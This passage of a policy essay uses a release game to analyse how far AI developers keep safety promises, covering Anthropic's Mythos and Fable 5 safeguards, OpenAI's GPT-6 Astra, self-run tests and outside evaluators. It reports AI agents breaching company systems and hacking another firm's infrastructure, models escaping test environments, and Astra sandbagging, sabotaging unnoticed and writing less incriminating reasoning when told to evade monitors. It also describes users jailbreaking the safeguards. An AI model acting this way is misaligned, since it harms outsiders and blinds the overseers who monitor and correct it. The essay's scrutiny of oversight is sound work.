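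Restricting access also drew political criticism. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* called the restriction excessive and likely to damage security in the long run. Mosk notes that it left firms in some countries less protected than firms in others. Such criticism pressures a developer to widen access, whether or not its safeguards are ready.

### From missing safeguards to Fable 5

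On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It expected a general release "in the near future", once it had developed such safeguards. Six days later, when it announced Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported swift progress and said it expected to bring Mythos-class models to all its customers "in the coming weeks". On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards.

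On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Vetted users got the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

The new safeguards were mainly classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers also caught harmless requests, and wrote that it had wanted to release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the release game, Anthropic chose a quick, imprecise fix, giving up some sales to frustrated users to avoid the longer delay that more precise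 safeguards would have required.

Anthropic offered much evidence that the repair worked. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. An outside tester reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought that ruling out such techniques was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them on a large scale.

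So how much of what Anthropic said in April did it keep?

| Statement | What happened | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **No plan to make Mythos Preview generally available** | Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which it also restricted to vetted users | Yes |
| **Mythos-class models need new safeguards before they reach everyone** | Fable 5 came with new classifiers | Yes, that they existed and roughly what they blocked |
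| **The safeguards must be strong enough** | Anthropic judged that they were | Only in part, because it had set no measurable standard in advance |

Anthropic's description of the condition varied. The April passage mentions a need to make progress on safeguards, but in June the company recalled having said that they must be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Outsiders cannot tell from either wording how to count the UK institute's partial success. If Anthropic had named a tester, a number of hours and a result that would block the release, anyone could have compared the June evidence with that standard. Without such a standard, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had become good enough in the week after 2 June or Anthropic had settled for less. The forecast of 28 May suggests that the work was already well advanced, so the sudden change of tone does not prove that Anthropic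 lowered its standard.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* stressed how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The release came 63 days after the April announcement, well short of the 168-day head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues calculate for this model. That head start, however, ends when attackers get the model's full abilities, and Fable 5, the public version, was meant to keep the most dangerous ones from them. The June release therefore ended the head start only if Fable 5's safeguards failed.

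Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* considered the cautious roll-out justified but said that users had apparently bypassed the safeguards shortly after the release, before the government forced Anthropic to take both models offline for a time. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards because customers had complained about refusals. It had said at launch that it would narrow them, and a more precise classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting through additional dangerous ones. But a gate applies only at release. A developer that passes it with broad safeguards can loosen them later, when paying customers ask it to, without breaking its promise.

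Those customers had been waiting since April. A commentator in an article that Low (2026) reposted said that calling a model too strong to sell is clever marketing, because nothing makes people want a product more than withholding it. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and limited how long subscribers could use it at no extra cost. The expected demand is only weak evidence for the marketing theory, because Fable 5 was also the most capable model Anthropic had ever put on general sale, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

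The episode is a fairly good example of a developer keeping a promise to delay, at least by Anthropic's own judgement. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would have withheld Mythos-class models for years if the safeguards had proved impossible to build. The most dangerous version was still restricted in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limited it to vetted organisations. Everyone else could buy Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. Selling both versions makes the restriction much cheaper, because Anthropic loses revenue only from customers who want what the safeguards block.

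### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer that cannot make a model safe enough to sell can also use it internally instead of fully releasing it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and reserve them for internal use. One idea is for companies to sell business or science products that draw on such models without releasing the models themselves.

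Internal use can be valuable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company's staff made heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release this "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. This isn't a clear case of a company giving up a product for safety, because Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell.

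In the release game, a developer withholds a model that failed its test, even with no penalty for releasing it, if keeping it internal is worth 75, because full release is worth only 70. The 75 could be 85 from internal use, which is worth that much only while nobody else has the model, minus an average loss of 10 from accidents.

Restricting the model to internal use leaves some of the risk. If the developer again bears a tenth of the total harm, internal use does expected harm of 100, compared with 300 for full release, and people outside the company bear 90 of the 100. Strangers have far fewer opportunities to misuse the model, but it can still exceed its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.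 Anthropic and Meta had separately reported that models escaped the closed environments where the companies were testing them. These incidents show that an unreleased model can affect outsiders, though not how large the harm will be.

An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

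Valuable internal use also weakens the gate before training. A developer bound to withhold a failed model, with only the original 30 to fall back on, stops before training if the chance of failure is above 6/7. With internal use worth 75, its expected payoff from training a model that will fail with chance *p* is

−40 + 100(1 − *p*) + 75*p* = 60 − 25*p*

This is still 35 when failure is certain. Some insiders told Mills that companies should stop training new models altogether. A developer with this much to gain from internal use would have no reason of its own to stop, even if it knew it could never release the new models.

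## The promise to delay until safeguards are ready: GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic set its condition for releasing Mythos-class models after it had already trained one. OpenAI wrote its rules for dangerous models in April 2025, almost 16 months before it had to consider applying the strictest of them to GPT-6 Astra, which reached the public in September 2026. Outsiders can therefore compare what OpenAI did with rules it had not written for that model.

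### The rules at High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For cybersecurity, the rules are roughly these:

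| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| **What OpenAI must do during development** | Apply security controls, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt until it has specified adequate standards, and have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
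| **What OpenAI must do before release** | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The same, for a more dangerous model |

The High rule is a promise to delay release. At Critical, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The document establishes when this halt would begin but does not specify the standards that would end it. An appendix gives examples of safeguards for High, but OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model yet and expected to update the framework before it had one.

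As that sentence is worded, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standards, which is much easier than meeting them. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and before release. But OpenAI did not define "sufficiently", and its leaders make the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards in some cases if a rival released a comparable model without them.

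An outside critic raised the problem soon after publication in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critic welcomed the attention to risks from internal use, which the previous version had covered in one sentence, but pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models, and that sufficiently minimising a risk could be the standard for any level of danger. The critic concluded that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

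### From the first warning to release

The first slowdown began in July because a different, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the runs resume one by one as it judged them safe.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards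 were in place, as the framework required. Within days, the company made clear that it would eventually release Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a training phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of such training was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI also said it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

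OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. It planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

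### Whether OpenAI did what it had promised

On a strict reading of the promise, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra completely until it had a Critical standard. Instead, it paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued smaller training runs under tighter controls. Its most direct statement of what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve came on 1 September, after the large run had restarted.

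On a lenient reading, OpenAI did more than it had promised. The framework calls for a halt when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, in the post where it also judged the safeguards sufficient. The required halt may therefore have lasted no time, but OpenAI had already been holding back work on Astra for 25 days because it suspected the model had reached that level. It had also listed new controls on the day it announced that suspicion, which might count as specifying a standard.

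The wording allows the lenient reading, but under that reading the rule on halting barely constrains a developer, who can end the halt by writing a document. That leaves the promise not to release the model until safeguards are good enough. By its own judgement, OpenAI kept that promise.

The two-week pause in training is weaker evidence than it looks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. But OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July. The pause seems to have started before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, and if so, the Critical rule did not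 cause it. The large run that stayed on hold until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the hold may not have delayed the version released in September.

That leaves the restrictions of 7 August and the later release date as the best evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did.

### The evidence behind the release

OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical is fairly persuasive, because the company had an interest in finding otherwise. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led trial, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. However,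 OpenAI had less reason to avoid calling the model Critical on 1 September than it would have had in early August, because by September it also considered the safeguards ready.

OpenAI's main evidence on misuse was a set of jailbreak requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. This figure does not estimate how often attackers will succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. It does show why a high refusal rate would not be enough without those defences.

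OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

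OpenAI intended monitoring to catch what training had missed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's research systems, monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varies a good deal between tasks. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools.

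OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed a weakness in this defence. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, because Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

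This affects how much weight the good test results deserve. The critic had warned in 2025 that behavioural tests cannot give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a model that meant to cause harm could behave well during them. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that Astra was doing this, but the company was less able to rule it out for Astra than for Sol, and still judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had not said in advance how much monitorability a Critical model needed, so nobody can say whether this loss of monitorability should have blocked the release.

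### Why waiting may have been the better choice

In the release game, the quick repair costs 25 and takes an unspecified time. Suppose that 5 of this pays for engineering and the rest is sales lost at 5 a week for four weeks. (These figures, too, are invented.) A repair that takes *t* weeks then leaves the developer with 95 − 5*t*, and it waits if

95 − 5*t* > 70 − *F*

where 70 is the payoff from releasing the faulty model at once and *F* is the penalty for breaking the promise.

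| Expected length of repair | Payoff from waiting | Release now, no penalty | Release now, penalty of 20 | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 weeks** | 75 | 70 | 50 | Waits in either case |
| **8 weeks** | 55 | 70 | 50 | Waits only if there is a penalty |
| **12 weeks** | 35 | 70 | 50 | Releases in either case |

Without a penalty, the developer waits for any repair that takes less than five weeks. Astra's 27-day delay is below that limit, but the limit comes from invented numbers, so this proves nothing by itself. The facts of the case also suggest that the developer lost fairly little by delaying.

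OpenAI said early on that it would release the model eventually, so it seems to have expected the repair to work. It had not announced a release date, and Axios reported in August that the timing was unclear. Ordinary testing might have taken some of the 27 days anyway. OpenAI also saved time by limiting the strongest cyber functions to testers, because it could sell the rest of the model without first making those functions safe for everyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses.

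OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a later proposal for shared limits on AI, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said pausing had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has an obvious reason to emphasise the burden of its caution, but the monitoring figure suggests that some of the expense was real. Much of it, though, fell on research into later models. A complete account of the game would have to include both that loss and Astra's missed sales, and OpenAI has published no figure for either.

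Releasing Astra immediately would also have been unusually risky in August. The Hugging Face attack was recent, and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that members of Congress were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. An accident with a model that OpenAI had just called potentially Critical could have brought lawsuits and strict legislation. If these risks raised the harm the developer expected to bear from 30 to 50, they would have the same effect as the penalty of 20 in the table, and the developer would wait for an eight-week repair too. Without a recent attack and pressure for legislation, the same developer might not wait that long.

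On this account the promise to delay was credible, but the reason may have been the circumstances of that summer more than the promise.

### What a kept promise reveals

The table suggests a way to measure how much outsiders can learn from a delay. A developer waits for a repair if waiting costs less than *L* + *F*, the harm it expects to bear from a bad release plus the penalty for breaking its word. If it knowingly accepts a cost of 25, outsiders learn that *L* + *F* is at least 25. But a developer with no repair available withholds the model permanently only if *L* + *F* is more than 70, the difference between revenue of 100 from full release and 30 from restricted access. Developers with totals of 30 and 80 would both have waited four weeks, but only the second would withhold a model it could not repair.

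Suppose an outsider considers 100 possible developers. Twenty would release a faulty model at once, 60 would wait only if they had little to lose by waiting, and 20 would withhold it for as long as necessary. If the outsider sees the developer wait when it has little to lose, they can rule out the first 20. The chance that the developer is one that would withhold the model for as long as necessary rises from 20% (20 in 100) to 25% (20 in 80). A second delay of this kind doesn't raise the chance further, because all 80 remaining developers would wait again. A delay when the developer has a lot to lose would be far more informative, because the 60 would release the model.

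OpenAI has since paused training, which is close to a second example of a delay that did it little harm. The pause began on 25 September, after its agents had exceeded their instructions. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences, so the pause seems to have lasted about four weeks at most. This is further evidence that OpenAI will accept a short interruption, including one in training, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a long one.

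Even a long delay can mislead outsiders about a developer's priorities if nobody planned it. In the example, a developer that has already paid for the engineering will wait up to six more weeks, because each week lowers its payoff by 5 and the harm from releasing the faulty model would lower it by 30. If the repair always seems to be three weeks away, the developer can end up waiting for months, which it would never have accepted at the start. The loss it expected when it chose to wait reveals its priorities, but outsiders usually see only how long it waited.

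A developer could make this visible by publishing its planned release date before the dangerous-ability tests and, as soon as a test fails, its estimate of how long the repair will take. OpenAI's decision to wait would have been strong evidence of a willingness to put safeguards first if it had planned to release Astra on 10 August and expected a six-month repair, but almost no evidence if it had planned a September release all along. What OpenAI published is consistent with either case.

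The clearest evidence would come from a model that sells well elsewhere or clearly would, has no known fix, and stays unreleased while a rival takes the customers. GPT-6 Astra was never in that position. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, but outsiders cannot tell whether that model was in that position.

### When the developer changes the rules

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update, and OpenAI released the model under the old version. The rewrite announced in August does not seem to have appeared since. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, gives early guidelines under which a team should make a structured, evidence-based argument that a major reinforcement learning run is safe before the run continues. OpenAI wrote that it was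 still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No new version is among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is an overview of the company's safeguards.

A developer might rewrite a promise because it has learned something or because the promise has become burdensome. OpenAI did learn something from the Hugging Face attack. Before the attack, it did not monitor every training and testing run in which a model used tools, because it had considered other work riskier. The attack happened during a test with the production safeguards switched off, and OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented it. A policy concerned mainly with release would have missed this kind of danger, so a wider policy is a reasonable response. However, the danger was partly foreseen. The 2025 framework already listed misbehaviour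 by the model during internal use, and the critic had called OpenAI's proposed safeguards against it inadequate.

OpenAI has also weakened its rules before. In its original framework, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test scores and safeguards. The critic wrote that OpenAI had ignored this commitment. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI decides a release warrants it, which the critic called weaker than the original promise but more honest.

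So far the changes of 2026 point mostly towards stricter practice, with more monitoring, better isolation and written safety arguments before training. But most of them describe what OpenAI does now or thinks developers should do, and it can relax a practice more easily than it can withdraw a published rule. Monitoring is the obvious candidate to be relaxed, because it uses computing power every day the model is in use, while a delay sets the developer back only once.

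Once the new framework appears, outsiders can apply it and the old one to the same test results. If the new rules would have delayed Astra longer, or would stop a later model that the old rules would have allowed, the change goes against OpenAI's interest in releasing models, which makes new knowledge the more likely explanation. If the new rules mainly let OpenAI proceed where the old ones required a halt, the reason for the change is harder to judge, because new facts can also justify looser rules, for instance if safeguards work better than anyone expected. OpenAI would then need to show evidence for this that holds for any developer's model, including those OpenAI has no interest in releasing.

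The date of publication also matters, because a developer that changes its rules before testing its next model does not yet know which version will suit it, while one that waits for the results can choose rules that let the model through. OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after it found that Astra might be Critical. The longer it takes to publish the new text, the more test results from later models it can consider when settling the wording.

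## Tests that the developer runs and judges itself

In the release game, everyone sees the test result. In practice, the developer usually chooses the test, sees the result first and decides what it means, so it may never have to break its promise. It can pick a test that the model is likely to pass, keep a bad result private, or conclude that the result does not count as a failure.

### Picking an easier test

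Suppose a commitment device stops the developer from releasing a model that fails, but the developer chooses the test. The model again has a dangerous fault with chance 0.4. If a faulty model passes, the developer releases it and gets 70. If it fails, the developer restricts it and gets 30. (The tests are invented, like the payoffs.)

| Test | Share of all models that are faulty but pass | Developer's expected total |
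|---|---|---|
| **Finds every fault** | 0% | 57 |
| **Misses half the faults** | 20% | 65 |
| **Misses every fault** | 40% | 73 |

With the useless test, the developer gets a total of 73, the same as an unbound developer whose audience mistakenly believes it. But the developer with the useless test does exactly what it promised. If the audience knew how weak the test was, it would not believe the promise, and the total would drop to 48. Judging a test, however, takes expertise and often requires details that the developer has not published.

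Repeating a test can have a similar effect. If a faulty model passes one time in five by luck, and the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the model will be reported as passing 67% of the time. Developers also have honest reasons to rerun tests, such as when the software breaks partway, so a second attempt doesn't prove bad faith.

The developer still has some use for a strict test, because it can't repair a fault it doesn't know about. With the quick repair, finding the fault raises the developer's payoff from 70 to 75. It could run a strict test for its engineers and a lenient one for the gate.

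### What a release tells outsiders

Subgame perfection rules out little in games with private results, so game theorists use sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. A sequential equilibrium specifies each player's plan and beliefs about what has happened so far. Each choice must be the best one given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be consistent with the players' plans.

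Suppose an unbound developer keeps its test result private, and the audience sees only that the model has gone on sale. The audience should expect the developer to release every model, including those that fail. If it instead expected the developer to withhold failed models, it would conclude that any released model had passed. But the developer would still release a failed model, because it gets 70 from releasing it and 30 from withholding it. Since the developer releases everything, the audience learns nothing from a release, and the chance that the model is faulty stays at 40%. Announcing "our model passed" doesn't change this, since a developer whose model failed would announce the same.

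The theory is less helpful if this developer unexpectedly holds a model back. Its plan never calls for withholding one, so the audience can't work out the chance of a fault from the plan. Kreps and Wilson ask what the audience would believe if players occasionally made mistakes, and sequential equilibrium allows more than one answer. The chance of a fault would still be 40% if developers with good and bad results were equally likely to withhold a model by mistake, but close to 100% if those with bad results did so far more often.

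### When silence is bad news

The outlook is better if the developer can prove its result. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie may end up revealing everything.

Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and customers pay an amount equal to the score they expect. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect the average and pay 60. Developers with 80 or 100 would do better by publishing their scores. Customers would then know that a silent developer had 20, 40 or 60 and would pay only 40, so a developer with 60 would publish too. The average among silent developers would then be 30, so a developer with 40 would publish as well. In the end, customers would correctly take silence to mean the worst score.

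For a pass-or-fail test, the argument takes one step. A developer that passed will prove it, so one that offers no proof must have failed. Outsiders therefore learn as much from private results as from public ones, but this does not make the developer keep its promise. Even when everyone has inferred that it failed, an unbound developer still prefers 70 to 30 and releases the model. Disclosure lets outsiders see the breach, but something else has to penalize it.

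The argument also depends on several conditions that AI tests often fail to meet.

Outsiders have to know that the developer has a result. Suppose that half of all developers in the example have not run the test, and that customers can't tell which. Those developers would score 60 on average, which raises what customers pay for a silent developer's model to about 51. Developers with scores of 20 or 40 can then stay silent and pass as untested. This problem is greatest during internal use, when outsiders may not know that the model exists.

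The developer must also be able to share its proof without much harm to itself or others. A full account of how a model writes exploits could help attackers, and training data could help competitors. A developer with a good result may therefore prefer to withhold the evidence, so outsiders can no longer infer failure from its silence.

Outsiders learn little from a true result if they cannot judge the test, because a developer can truthfully publish an excellent score on a useless test.

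Finally, buyers put pressure on the developer to disclose its results only if they would pay less for a model that tested as dangerous. Customers in the example would, but much of the harm from an AI model falls on people who didn't buy it, so real customers may not. A business that wants to find flaws in its own software may even pay more for a model that scores high on a hacking test, though the same skill makes the model more dangerous to the public.

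### The penalty for a breach that may go unnoticed

In the basic game, releasing a failed model brings the developer 40 more than withholding it, so any penalty above 40 deters a breach that everyone sees. If outsiders detect a breach only with chance *q*, the developer expects to pay *qF* and keeps its promise if

*qF* > 40, which means *F* > 40/*q*

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
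|---|---|
| **1** | 40 |
| **0.5** | 80 |
| **0.2** | 200 |
| **0.05** | 800 |

If the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty has to be more than twice the model's revenue of 100. A developer with assets of 150 could not pay it and would release the model, whether the penalty came from a court or from lost customers.

Larger penalties also increase the developer's losses from false accusations. Suppose outsiders wrongly accuse a developer of a breach in 5% of the cases where its model really passed. With a penalty of 200, the developer loses an average of 10 each time it releases a model that passed. Since the model passes six times in ten, the developer's expected total falls from 57 to 51, and its advantage over an unbound developer shrinks from 9 to 3. If the rate of false accusations rose above 7.5%, the developer would rather not bind itself.

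Vague release conditions raise both risks, because a developer can argue that a bad result was a pass and a critic can argue that a good one was a failure. Better detection of broken promises therefore helps more than a larger penalty, and the easiest way to improve it would be to state beforehand exactly which result blocks the release. AI companies have often made their conditions less specific instead.

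### Moving the gate

The clearest example is from October 2024, when Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. Its current policy goes further. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks for strong arguments instead, because AI is developing too fast to settle the details now.

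A fixed test can become too easy or measure the wrong thing, and a developer can train its model to do well on it. A general argument about risk can also include evidence of dangers that nobody thought to test for. But an argument doesn't produce a score that outsiders can compare with the promise. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' arguments are adequate.

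A developer could keep most of the flexibility without this drawback by publishing a test and a failing score in advance, and reserving the right to overrule a pass but not a failure. A bad test would then occasionally cause a delay.

Anthropic changed its Level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards. The standard had required protection against employees stealing the model weights. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. The standard already excluded the most capable attackers, such as state programmes that specifically target the company, and the revision added these insiders to that group.

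Critics answered that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had such access, or could therefore tell whether the change was minor. They also objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. The objection about timing is stronger. Stopping a trusted engineer from stealing weights is very difficult, and the old requirement may have been unrealistic for any AI company. But Anthropic could have said so a year earlier, when it did not yet know which model would have to meet the standard. Anthropic broke no promise when it released Opus 4, because it had already changed the promise.

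A developer may also have more than one set of rules. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended this document and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps a company that is still learning, but every added option makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its word.

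Anthropic is not unusually vague for an AI company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

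Under Stelling and colleagues' benchmark, a company should commit to halting development or release if it can't reach the required level of safeguards. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The benchmark places the commitment to halt under risk analysis and evaluation, which also covers how much risk a company accepts and how it measures that risk. The median score in this area was 17%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 39% here, the lowest such figure among the study's four areas, compared with 75% for governance.

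These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules. But the written text matters a great deal for judging whether a promise is credible, because outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it never promised. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. When a framework uses a word like "severe" without a measure, the developer decides for itself whether a test result qualifies.

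### A threshold near the number two

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much can depend on how a developer reads its own results. One way a model can cross the company's threshold for automated research is if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, probably because of automation. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

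*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

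The public sentence contained nothing false, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was clearly below the threshold, when the company itself was unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

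Anthropic publicly disclosed that the threshold had moved. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Such a list lets outsiders who can get the evidence apply the old rule as well as the new one.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders learned about the private estimate only because Anthropic had let METR read it. An evaluator with access can raise the chance of detecting a breach. If that chance rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty needed in the release game would fall from 200 to 50. The size of the increase depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and publish.

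| Evaluators | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR, on misalignment at Anthropic (October 2026)** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| **METR, on automated research at Anthropic (November 2026)** | Also scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
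| **METR staff inside Anthropic** | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| **Four organisations inside OpenAI** | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but more because of its models' limited abilities than because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

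Anthropic allowed these criticisms to be published, which counts in its favour. The right to veto is still a problem, because readers can take silence as bad news only if they know that a review exists. A developer that blocked a review and never mentioned it would look the same to readers as one that had never commissioned any.

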